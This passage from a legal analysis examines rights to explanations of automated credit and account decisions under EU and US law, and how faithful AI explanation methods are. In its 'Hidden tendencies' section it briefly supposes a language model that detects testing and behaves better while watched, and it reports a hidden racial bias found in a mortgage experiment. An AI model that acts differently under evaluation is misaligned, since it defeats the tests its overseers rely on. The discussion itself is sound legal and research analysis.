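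The published accounts of these cases do not mention an authority using Article 58(1)(e) to examine a model. The Datenschutzbehörde did not need to examine the model to establish that no human had been involved in the energy refusal. It relied on the supplier's own statements and on the timing, since nobody could check an application, query a database, decide and write a reply in one minute. The closest thing to a technical inspection is the work of the court-appointed expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

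Another Austrian case suggests why an authority might want to check a company's claims itself. A credit agency had told a man that it made no automated decisions and had no specific scores for him. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that scores the agency had sent to other companies in 2016 and 2018 came to light only during the court proceedings. The agency also claimed trade secrecy but did not give the court the material to assess, despite repeated requests. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ordered the agency to explain its scoring within four weeks.

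### Few cases, and slow ones

These cases are few for a regulation that has applied since 2018, and most concern credit. People who complain can wait years for a result.

| Case | Start | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, Wiesbaden | Loan refused in 2018 | November 2025 | Authority must make SCHUFA explain |
| Credit agency, Vienna | Complaint in December 2018 | May 2025 | Agency must explain within four weeks |
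| Mail-order credit check, Vienna | Request in April 2021 | June 2026 | Court annuls the ruling for the applicant |
| Credit agency, Bayreuth | First disputed score in December 2022 | April 2025 | Agency must recalculate scores without each item |
| KSV1870, Vienna | Contract refused in October 2023 | September 2025 | Agency and supplier must explain within four weeks |

Some of the delay came from waiting for the CJEU, so later cases may move faster. But even two years is a long time for someone who needs a loan or an electricity contract. A company can also replace a language model several times in two years, so when a court orders an explanation of the original decision, it may no longer be possible to run the old version.

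Since 2023, courts have ordered companies to disclose more detail, from aggregate weightings in Amsterdam to the effect of every item in Bayreuth. Both kinds of disclosure suit systems with a limited number of defined inputs. Where the accounts describe the software, it uses rules or statistical scores, and none mentions a language model. Courts have therefore not yet had to decide what happens when a company cannot say how its model reached a result.

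### The proposed new Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to automate decisions. It would rewrite the prohibition in Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

The Datenschutzbehörde came close to this position under the existing text. The energy supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking each one by hand for half an hour would take about 18 full-time employees. It accepted that automation was necessary, but held that the supplier still had to explain its decisions. Under the Commission's version, companies would not need to make that argument about staffing. They would still have to explain automated decisions under Article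 15, so the main effect might be to increase the number of automated decisions they have to explain.

Another part of the package would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect a driver who wants evidence for an employment claim. The CJEU has already moved some way in this direction. In March 2026 it held that a company may refuse even a first request if it is abusive, according to Reed Smith's *Access denied*.

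Neither change was law by June 2026, when PPC Land still described the Omnibus as a proposal. If the final text leaves Article 22 unchanged, as the March draft compromise did, the existing prohibition and the disputes about which scores count as decisions will continue.

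## Reasons for refusal in consumer and credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty applies whether a machine or a loan officer made the decision, so US applicants do not have to prove that the decision was automated, a requirement that has defeated several GDPR claims. US regulators have come close to saying that lenders may not use a model they cannot explain.

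### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide a discriminatory one, and a refused applicant who knows the reasons can correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving everything it needs to decide. The notice must state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

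Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot just cite its "internal standards or policies" or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In the loan example, if a US bank's software gave the applicant a low score, the bank would have to name the factors that made the score low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusal, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary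 also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A list of up to four short phrases can therefore satisfy US law, whereas the CJEU wants people to understand the procedure that produced the result.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender relies on outside information, such as a credit report. The lender must disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires, since what lowered the score may not be what led the lender to refuse. According to the compliance site RegAlert, the lender's notice must also state that the credit agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The lender therefore has to explain the refusal even if another company calculated the score, which is roughly the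 opposite of the CJEU's approach in the SCHUFA case, where the court treated the agency's score as a decision in its own right.

### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average are the principal reasons. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to either method's.

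These two methods can disagree, even for a model as small as the toy credit model. Suppose the cut-off is 0, and an applicant earns 30,000 and has missed one payment. She gets 1.5 points for income and −2 for the missed payment, so she fails with −0.5. Suppose also that the other applicants have these averages:

| | This applicant | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
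| Missed payments | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the refused applicant is 0.7 points short on income and even with them on missed payments, so the principal reason is her income. Compared with all applicants, she is 1 point short on income and 1.5 points short on missed payments, so the principal reason is missed payments. Both answers are acceptable, and nothing about the model is hidden. The principal reason depends partly on the comparison group, and examining the model's internals cannot settle which group is right.

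Neither method transfers easily to a large language model, which does not award separate points for factors such as income and missed payments. It is also hard to say whether another method gives "substantially similar" results without those points for comparison.

### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which set out its view of the law for the agencies that enforce it. In Circular 2022-03, it wrote that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that they cannot defend themselves by saying a model is too complicated to understand. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the checklist in Regulation B's sample notice if that was not the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would probably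 have to say more than "purchasing history".

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, explains that the CFPB did not want anyone to enforce the documents while it reviewed them. The withdrawal is not necessarily final.

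ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still bind lenders. The circulars only interpreted them, and their main conclusion follows almost directly from the commentary. A lender that does not know which factors led to a refusal cannot describe them accurately, and the commentary contains no exception for complicated models. Still, the withdrawal removed the clearest federal statement on the subject, and it may mean the CFPB is less likely to bring such a case. Refused applicants can still sue under ECOA for their actual losses and up to $10,000 each in punitive damages. State authorities can also act, and one did so two months after the withdrawal.

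### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The payment settled several allegations, so the amount cannot be attributed to bad refusal notices alone. One allegation was that Earnest scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate at their college, which hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Another was that it automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. Earnest denied all the allegations.

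The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the alleged faults in the notices. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, so employees picked a different reason. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out, without any insight into the lending model, why it had refused the application.

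Only the second problem has much to do with opaque models. A lender can send inaccurate notices even when its model is interpretable. Earnest's refinancing model, for example, began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen, so an analyst could have found the true reasons for a refusal. Applicants allegedly got wrong reasons because of a badly designed menu.

The settlement nevertheless requires Earnest to have methods to ensure "the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting" and to be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice. Earnest must also keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, and compile a yearly inventory that includes the training data and parameters of each underwriting model. A lender that rented a closed language model would struggle to complete that inventory.

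These terms bind only Earnest, and the settlement does not define "interpretable". A scorecard would clearly qualify, but it is uncertain whether a neural network would if separate software generated its reasons. Massachusetts relied on a less unusual legal basis, treating violations of ECOA and Regulation B as violations of its own consumer protection law, which does not depend on the CFPB's guidance or willingness to enforce.

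### The EU Consumer Credit Directive

EU member states had to apply Directive 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive, from 20 November 2026. It generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for human intervention, give her point of view, have the lender review its decision, and demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision.

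The directive uses some of the GDPR's vocabulary but has a wider trigger than Article 22, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, not rest on it alone. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the software's recommendation, the gap Metikoš criticised in the Uber and Ola judgments. A bank that uses a language model only to read payslips would probably also fall under Article 18(8). The directive also requires an explanation of the risks of the processing, which the GDPR's wording does not. A bank might meet this duty by warning that the software sometimes misreads documents.

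Since both laws refer to the "logic" of the processing, courts will probably interpret the word the same way in both. If so, a counterfactual explanation could again be enough.

Article 18(3) could matter more to refused applicants, because it requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Someone who learned that her dog had lowered her score could object that owning a dog is not a financial circumstance. Regulation B gives an American applicant no similar objection if the age of her car counted against her, because it requires the lender's stated reason to be accurate but not relevant.

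Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, because an applicant needs to know whether the result was legally justified as well as how the system reached it. This reading seems sensible for someone who wants to contest a refusal. It would require more from lenders, but interpretability evidence would not help them much with the legal justification, because the model's activations cannot show whether a factor was a lawful ground for refusal.

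Górski also concludes that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring. Article 86(3) limits that right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it, and the directive provides it. An applicant who is refused a mortgage might still need Article 86, since the directive does not cover mortgages.

### California and Colorado

From 1 January 2027, two US states will apply rules to automated decisions in several fields, including lending, housing, employment and healthcare. California's rules are regulations under its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Colorado's are in a statute from May 2026 that replaced the state's better-known AI Act of 2024 before that act took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

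| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Systems covered | Those that substantially replace human decisions | Those whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Notice beforehand | Details of how the system works and how to opt out | A short notice that the organisation uses such a system |
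| Information afterwards | On request, how the system processed the person's data and what it produced | After an adverse outcome, a description of the decision and the system's role |
| Ways to object | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

California's right of access extends to the "parameters" behind the output, which more likely means the factors that the system took into account than the model's weights. Weights are the usual meaning in machine learning, but that reading would entitle a consumer to billions of numbers. The rules won't cover many loans, because the CCPA exempts much of the data that banks collect under federal financial privacy law. Colorado's statute applies to several kinds of data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

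The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the deployer 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the part the system played in it. A lender can use its federal adverse action notice only if it also contains everything Colorado requires. The person can then ask for a human review. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output, but the statute exempts source code, model weights and other trade secrets from this requirement.

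The state attorney general has to write more detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require specific principal reasons in much the same terms as Regulation B. As in federal law, "internal standards or policies" would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. The draft goes further than Regulation B by requiring a company that relied on a score, or on something it inferred about the person, to disclose that score or inference and identify the personal data behind it.

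Colorado's statute also requires developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need to write these disclosures, and to tell them if any is withheld. The August draft adds that a developer "should" provide instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the reasoning and primary factors behind a particular output. In one of its examples, a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models would have to obtain those firms' documentation, to the extent possible, and pass it on to its customers. However, the statute excludes a developer whose component ends up in such a system without the developer's actual knowledge, and requires disclosures only for systems that their developers marketed, configured or licensed for decisions of this kind.

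The department published a revised draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could also delay the statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the statute exempts many likely users of automated decisions and that only the attorney general can enforce it. A refused borrower in Colorado could therefore sue over a defective federal notice but not a defective state one.

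### A ban on models that lenders cannot explain

One could argue that these rules already require interpretability evidence indirectly. A lender must state accurate, specific reasons, and it cannot lawfully use a model if it cannot find out the reasons for the model's decisions. On this argument, only an examination of the internals can reveal why a complex model reached its result, so developers who want to sell to lenders will have to produce interpretability evidence.

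The first two steps are sound. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* likewise advises employers that the draft rules would bar them from using a hiring tool if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for an individual result. The CFPB took this position for lenders in a 2022 circular, and its later withdrawal of the circular did not change the wording of Regulation B.

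The third step is much weaker, because lenders have several ways to find reasons without examining the internals of a complex model. The easiest is to use a simpler model. Górski reports that financial institutions often prefer simple models that their staff can work with easily. One such model is logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted factors, much like the toy credit model, and converts the total into a probability. An analyst can read off how much each factor contributed. These lenders use information from inside their models, but they don't need interpretability research to get it.

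A lender can also keep a complex model and derive reason codes afterwards. A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "recent missed payments", attached to a factor. One common tool, SHAP, supplies the applicant's details to the model one at a time, in every possible order (or a sample of them), and averages how much each detail changes the score. The model in the earlier example subtracts 5 points for a closed account, an overdue phone bill or both. If an applicant has both, whichever detail SHAP supplies first lowers the score by 5 points and the other changes nothing, so SHAP assigns each −2.5. The Bayreuth method, which removes one item at a time, would assign both zero. Another tool, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the applicant's, and takes the reasons from the simple model. Both tools can work with behavioural evidence alone, so lenders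 can generate reasons without the developer's help, whether or not those reasons are accurate enough.

A bank can also use a language model only to extract data from the applicant's documents and leave the decision to a scorecard, which supplies the principal reasons. If the model misread a payslip, the notice would still correctly list income as the factor, and the applicant could show that the figure was wrong without anyone having to know why the model misread it.

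The bank could instead let an employee decide after reading the model's summary. For human decisions, the CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to relate to the factors that the person actually reviewed. This makes the notice easier to write, but if the employee merely follows the model's recommendation, the stated reasons may have little to do with the outcome. When a system combines scoring and human judgment, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed. This rule is harder to apply when a model has already influenced what the employee reads.

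The argument would be strongest against a lender that feeds a whole file to a language model and bases its decision on the model's answer. Even this lender could apply the Bayreuth method to passages in the file. If someone showed that the method had identified the wrong factors, a court might reject the evidence, and the lender would then need a better method or a different model. But Regulation B does not prescribe a method, and it expressly excuses lenders from explaining how or why a factor mattered, which is where interpretability research would be most useful.

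The duty to give reasons therefore creates some pressure for interpretability, mostly by making simple models more attractive. It can keep a model out of lending decisions without requiring anyone to study the model. A developer of a general-purpose model who offered no usable reasons would usually lose a customer.

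## Whether the duty to explain reaches the model's developer

A lender can stop using a model it cannot explain, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a refused applicant a direct claim to an explanation from the model's developer. A court could try to extend the duty to the developer by treating it as the decision-maker, or by requiring it to help the lender explain the decision. Developers also make automated decisions themselves, such as closing users' accounts, and must explain some of them. These duties could produce useful information, but probably not interpretability evidence.

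### What each company owes

Under the GDPR, the bank in the loan example is the controller because it decided to use the applicant's data to assess her loan, so it must explain the refusal. The software firm is probably a processor, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it is probably a further processor. Article 28 requires a processor's contract to commit it to helping the controller answer people's requests, "insofar as this is possible", and the software firm must put the same duty in its contract with the developer. A developer that only publishes a model for others to run never handles the applicant's documents, so it has no such duty.

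Under the AI Act, the bank is the deployer, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the developer is the provider of the model. The Act classes the software firm's system as high-risk because it assesses people's credit. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) calls firms like this one integrators because they build another company's model into a product and decide what the product is for.

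| Company | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Explains the refusal to the applicant | Explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already requires this |
| Software firm | Helps the bank answer her | Designs the system so that the bank can interpret its output |
| Developer | Helps too, if it processes her documents | Documents the model for the software firm and agrees on further help |

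The bank must also keep the logs a high-risk system generates, for at least six months according to Teichmann. Some GDPR cases have taken longer than that, lasting years. The Act does not require the logs to include the model's activations.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as employment, education and credit. The right does not extend to critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

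Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. If a bank employee reads a score and then refuses a mortgage, the applicant still has a right to an explanation. But Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides that right. This excludes most consumer loans, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers, and now seems to exclude fully automated decisions, which the GDPR covers. Dirutigliano and Baldini argue that Article 86 complements the GDPR, but their argument is weaker now that the CJEU has confirmed the right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 therefore matters most where a human made the final decision and no other law requires reasons.

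The deployer has to answer because, according to recital 93 of the Act, it is best placed to understand how the system will be used in practice. This makes sense for the main elements of the decision, since the bank knows its own cut-off and lending policy. Read literally, Article 86 requires less information about the model than the CJEU's judgment does, because the Article does not cover the procedure and principles that produced the result. A court could still interpret the word "meaningful" to require more.

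It may be years before anyone knows whether the duty to explain reaches the model's developer. Dirutigliano and Baldini point out that the Commission is not required to issue guidance on Article 86. They quote De Mulder and Valcke, who compare requiring models to be explainable, without any measure of explainability, to telling people to drive slowly without setting a speed limit.

Enforcement is also uncertain. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as product safety law whose institutions supervise products in the market and do not hear individual cases. They find no individual right of redress, but accept that national courts might let people rely on some provisions directly. An applicant can complain to a regulator under Article 85 of the Act, whereas the woman in Bayreuth could sue the credit agency herself under the GDPR.

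### Information passed down the supply chain

Several provisions of the AI Act require one company to pass information to the next. Under Article 13, the software firm must design its system so that it is transparent enough for the bank to interpret the output. European standards bodies are still working out what this means in practice.

Article 25(4) requires the software firm and the developer to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added "AI model" to the list of supplies that require such an agreement and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools do not need an agreement, but developers of general-purpose models do, even if they release the models under an open-source licence. A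 developer could hardly negotiate with every firm that downloads its model, so it would probably have to offer standard terms.

The developer's help must follow the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This phrase could eventually support a demand for interpretability tools, but only after experts broadly accept that those tools work. Until then, a developer can reply that no acknowledged method exists for explaining an individual output from its model's activations.

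Article 25(2) covers the case where the bank skips the software firm and instead uses an ordinary AI assistant to assess loans. By giving the assistant a high-risk purpose, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

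Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the developer to document its model for firms that build on it. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release date and how it interacts with other software. The software firm could not learn from these why one applicant got a low score. The developer must also describe the model's limitations, which could be more useful. For instance, if the developer warned that the model often misreads scanned tables, the bank would know to check the figures from her payslips. Teichmann notes that the arrangement depends heavily on the quality and completeness of the developer's documentation.

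### When the duties apply

Only some of these duties apply so far. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Omnibus postponed Articles 13 and 25 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The GDPR amendments from the same legislative package were handled separately, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that they were still being negotiated.

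The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 does not need those rules because it refers directly to the list in Annex III. This argument might succeed, but she will probably have to wait until the classification rules apply.

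Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps an older system unchanged could therefore refuse applicants for years without owing them an explanation under Article 86. Software built on a language model may lose this exemption sooner, because replacing the model with a newer one could well count as a significant change.

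### Treating the developer as the maker of the score

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated a credit agency's score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The bank in the loan example draws just as strongly on a number that a language model produced. One could argue that the developer made the decision too, and so owes the applicant an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR.

This argument has some force because the CJEU wanted to make sure someone had to explain the score. If neither the bank nor the software firm knows why the model gave the applicant a low score, she is in much the same position as the woman SCHUFA had scored.

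The argument would probably fail anyway, because SCHUFA was a controller. It held data on consumers, chose how to score them and sold the results. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model does none of this. In the loan case, the software firm decided to assess applicants and wrote the instructions that define the score, and the bank set the cut-off. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, say that any output of such a system depends on both the developer's model and the customer's adaptations. They argue that a developer should generally not be liable for problems that arise only from how a customer applies its model, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations. Their reasoning fits the loan case well, although they are writing about compliance and liability, not about who counts as a controller.

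Extending the judgment to developers might not get the applicant an explanation either. SCHUFA knew its formula, but a language model's developer has the weights and cannot readily explain how they produced her score, so it would first have to investigate.

The outcome would be different if a developer sold its own credit scores, based on data it had collected and criteria it had chosen. It would then owe an explanation for the same reason as SCHUFA, whether or not it had trained the model itself.

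### Making the developer help the bank

Many people would say that a bank cannot truthfully explain a language model's output without the developer. The legal scholar Simona Demková, quoted by Dirutigliano and Baldini, makes a similar objection to Article 86, calling it "unrealistic and flawed" to expect the deployer to give a meaningful explanation without involving the provider, which holds key information about the system's inner workings. Dirutigliano and Baldini add that a deployer may have to get this information by contract, often from a company with more bargaining power. They find no clear duty on the provider to help with the explanation.

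Still, the existing rules can be combined to create such a duty. The bank needs to interpret the output to explain its decision, so Article 13 requires the software firm to make this possible. If the software firm needs the developer's help, Article 25(4) requires the two to agree on that help. Article 28 of the GDPR provides a more direct basis for the duty when the developer processes the applicant's documents.

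This argument partly succeeds, and it is the most promising way to reach the developer. But each company has to pass on only what the next one needs. The bank can meet most of its duty with behavioural evidence, such as a counterfactual explanation. To produce one, the software firm needs only ordinary access to the model, preferably with continued access to the version that scored the applicant. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model for a related reason, because testing it separately can show whether a fault came from the model or from the customer's changes.

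Demková is right that the developer often knows things the bank needs, such as the model's typical errors and recent changes to it. Demková's objection is weaker if it assumes the developer also knows why the model refused a particular person. Usually nobody knows why, and a duty to cooperate does not clearly oblige the developer to find out.

Courts could raise the standard for explanations. Dirutigliano and Baldini suggest that an adequate explanation might include "a causal narrative", since correlations alone may not help someone contest a decision. If a court required this and rejected counterfactuals as proof of what caused the result, the bank would need more from its suppliers. The software firm could then insist on recording and altering the model's activations, and the words "technical access" in Article 25(4) are broad enough to cover that. But this would be a large demand to base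 on one refused mortgage, and the bank could avoid it by using a simpler model.

### When the developer closes an account

Suppose a freelance translator does most of her work with an AI assistant. The developer's software finds signs of fraud in her conversations and closes her account, and no employee reviews the case. The developer is the controller because it decided to monitor its users and chose how. If the closure affects her significantly enough, the developer owes her the same kind of explanation a bank owes a refused borrower. The Amsterdam judgments on Uber and Ola drivers support this.

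The claim depends on how much losing the account affects the user. A translator who loses her income has a good case, but someone who used the assistant for recipes and can switch to a competitor probably does not. A company that loses its account has no right of access, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The claim would also fail if an employee had genuinely reviewed the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act would not offer an alternative, because Annex III does not list the policing of user accounts.

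Within these limits, the duty plainly reaches the developer. The developer also cannot use the usual excuse that a supplier controls access to the model's internals, because it has that access itself. If a language model judged the conversations, a court could directly ask whether "the procedure and principles actually applied" include what happened inside the model.

Even so, the developer could probably comply by identifying the messages that triggered the closure, the rule they appeared to break and the threshold for closing an account. It could check that those messages caused the closure by resubmitting the conversations without them. The translator would learn why she lost her account, but very little about the model she had used for her translations.

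### Hidden tendencies

An explanation duty concerns a single decision about one person. It covers the use of that person's data, and the explanation must make sense to someone without technical training. These limits suit someone who was refused a loan, but they exclude most of what interpretability researchers want to know.

The mortgage experiment with Gemma found a hidden racial bias behind even-handed decisions. Suppose a bank used this model and refused a Black applicant, who asked whether her name had counted against her. The bank could resubmit her application with a different name and, if the result stayed the same, truthfully tell her that the name had made no difference. It would not have to mention that a little retraining might bring the bias out, because the CJEU's test concerns what the controller actually did with her data.

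Some harms involve no decision. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a language model that falsely accuses a law professor of criminal misconduct. The professor can object that the statement is inaccurate, but he has no automated decision to ask about unless someone relies on the statement to decide something about him.

The duty to explain is even less likely to reach questions about safety. A model might detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test. This would matter a great deal to anyone who relied on the results, but it might not yet have affected any identifiable person. The evidence would come from thousands of test runs and measurements of activations, which are mostly not personal data and would mean nothing to most people. A borrower could not obtain it by asking why a bank had refused her a loan. If ten thousand refused borrowers asked, each would be entitled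 to an explanation of her own refusal. By comparing their answers they might find a pattern in the model's outputs, but they would not have evidence of its internal workings.

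## Whether explanations match what the model did

Behavioural explanations, such as a counterfactual or a model's own written reasons, can sound right but be wrong about how the model reached its result. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the output. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the factors that caused the output. Interpretability methods can expose some unfaithful explanations, but their results also need checking.

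### One scorecard, several true explanations

Imagine a lender that uses this scorecard and approves anyone with at least 400 points:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands + 10 × years at address − 40 × missed payments

An applicant earns 35,000, has lived at her address for four years and has missed one payment. She scores 300 + 70 + 40 − 40 = 370 points, so the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 410 and passed.

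This counterfactual explanation is certain, because the formula gives the same result every time and anyone who has it can check the sum. But she would also have reached 400 with 15,000 more in income, or with three more years at her address. All of these explanations are true, and the lender can choose which to give her. None of them would show that one missed payment subtracts as many points as 20,000 of income adds, or that the scorecard counts against people who move often, though she could work out both from the formula.

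### The same file a hundred times

Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a language model that reads her file and approves or refuses her. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same file can get different answers. To find out how much each detail matters, the software firm runs three versions of the file 100 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Approvals in 100 runs |
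|---|---|
| As filed | 30 |
| Without the missed payment | 71 |
| With only the surname changed | 48 |

Removing the missed payment raises approvals by 41 in 100, with a margin of error of about 13, so the missed payment clearly affects how the model treats this file. Changing the surname raises approvals by 18 in 100, with a similar margin. The surname very probably matters too, though its effect could be as small as 5 in 100.

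But the lender made only one decision about her, and the totals don't show how that decision would have changed. If each of the original 100 runs were replayed with the same random choices but without the missed payment, approvals would rise from 30 to 71, so at least 41 of the 70 refusals would become approvals. If her refusal was typical of those 70, there is at least a 59% chance that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. The chance could be as high as 100%, because some of the original approvals could also become refusals, leaving the totals the same. The same reasoning gives a chance of between 26% and 69% that she would have got the loan with the other surname. More runs would make the totals more precise but would not narrow these ranges to a single figure.

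The lender could truthfully tell her that the missed payment counted against her but leave out the surname, which her lawyer would most want to know about. Someone also had to think of changing the surname to test its effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to look for factors that models do not mention. A language model writes two versions of each loan application, one where a chosen concept is clearly present and one where it is clearly absent, and keeps everything else the same.

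Even a clear effect of the surname would not show why it matters. The model might associate the surname with an ethnic group, or it might treat an unfamiliar name as a sign that the payslips belong to someone else. Testing many surnames from several groups would help separate these possibilities. Results also differ between models and set-ups. Gemma approved mortgage applications with Black-associated and White-associated names almost equally often, but *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants differently by race. That experiment used 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real records and stated each applicant's race outright.

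The firm can sometimes avoid doing a hundred runs by reading the model's logits, the numbers from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next word. Tripathy and Buckmann took Gemma's decisions from its logits, which also showed how close each decision was. This works when the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of approval depends on what it happens to write, so the firm still has to sample many runs.

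### Choosing among attributions

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. SHAP and LIME, the tools lenders use to generate reason codes, both work this way. For the scorecard, the shares can be the points themselves: 70 for income, 40 for the address and −40 for the missed payment. A complicated model has no such list of points, so the tool has to rely on assumptions, and the shares depend on which ones it uses.

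Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that this makes such tools unsuitable where the person explaining and the person asking have opposing interests. A doctor and a software company both want a diagnostic tool to work, so they have reason to look for the most informative explanation. A bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge it has reason to look for the explanation that is hardest to challenge. They found four choices that let a bank influence the result without lying:

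- the explanation tool
- the tool's settings
- the model, since two equally accurate models can give different explanations
- the group of people with whom the tool compares the applicant

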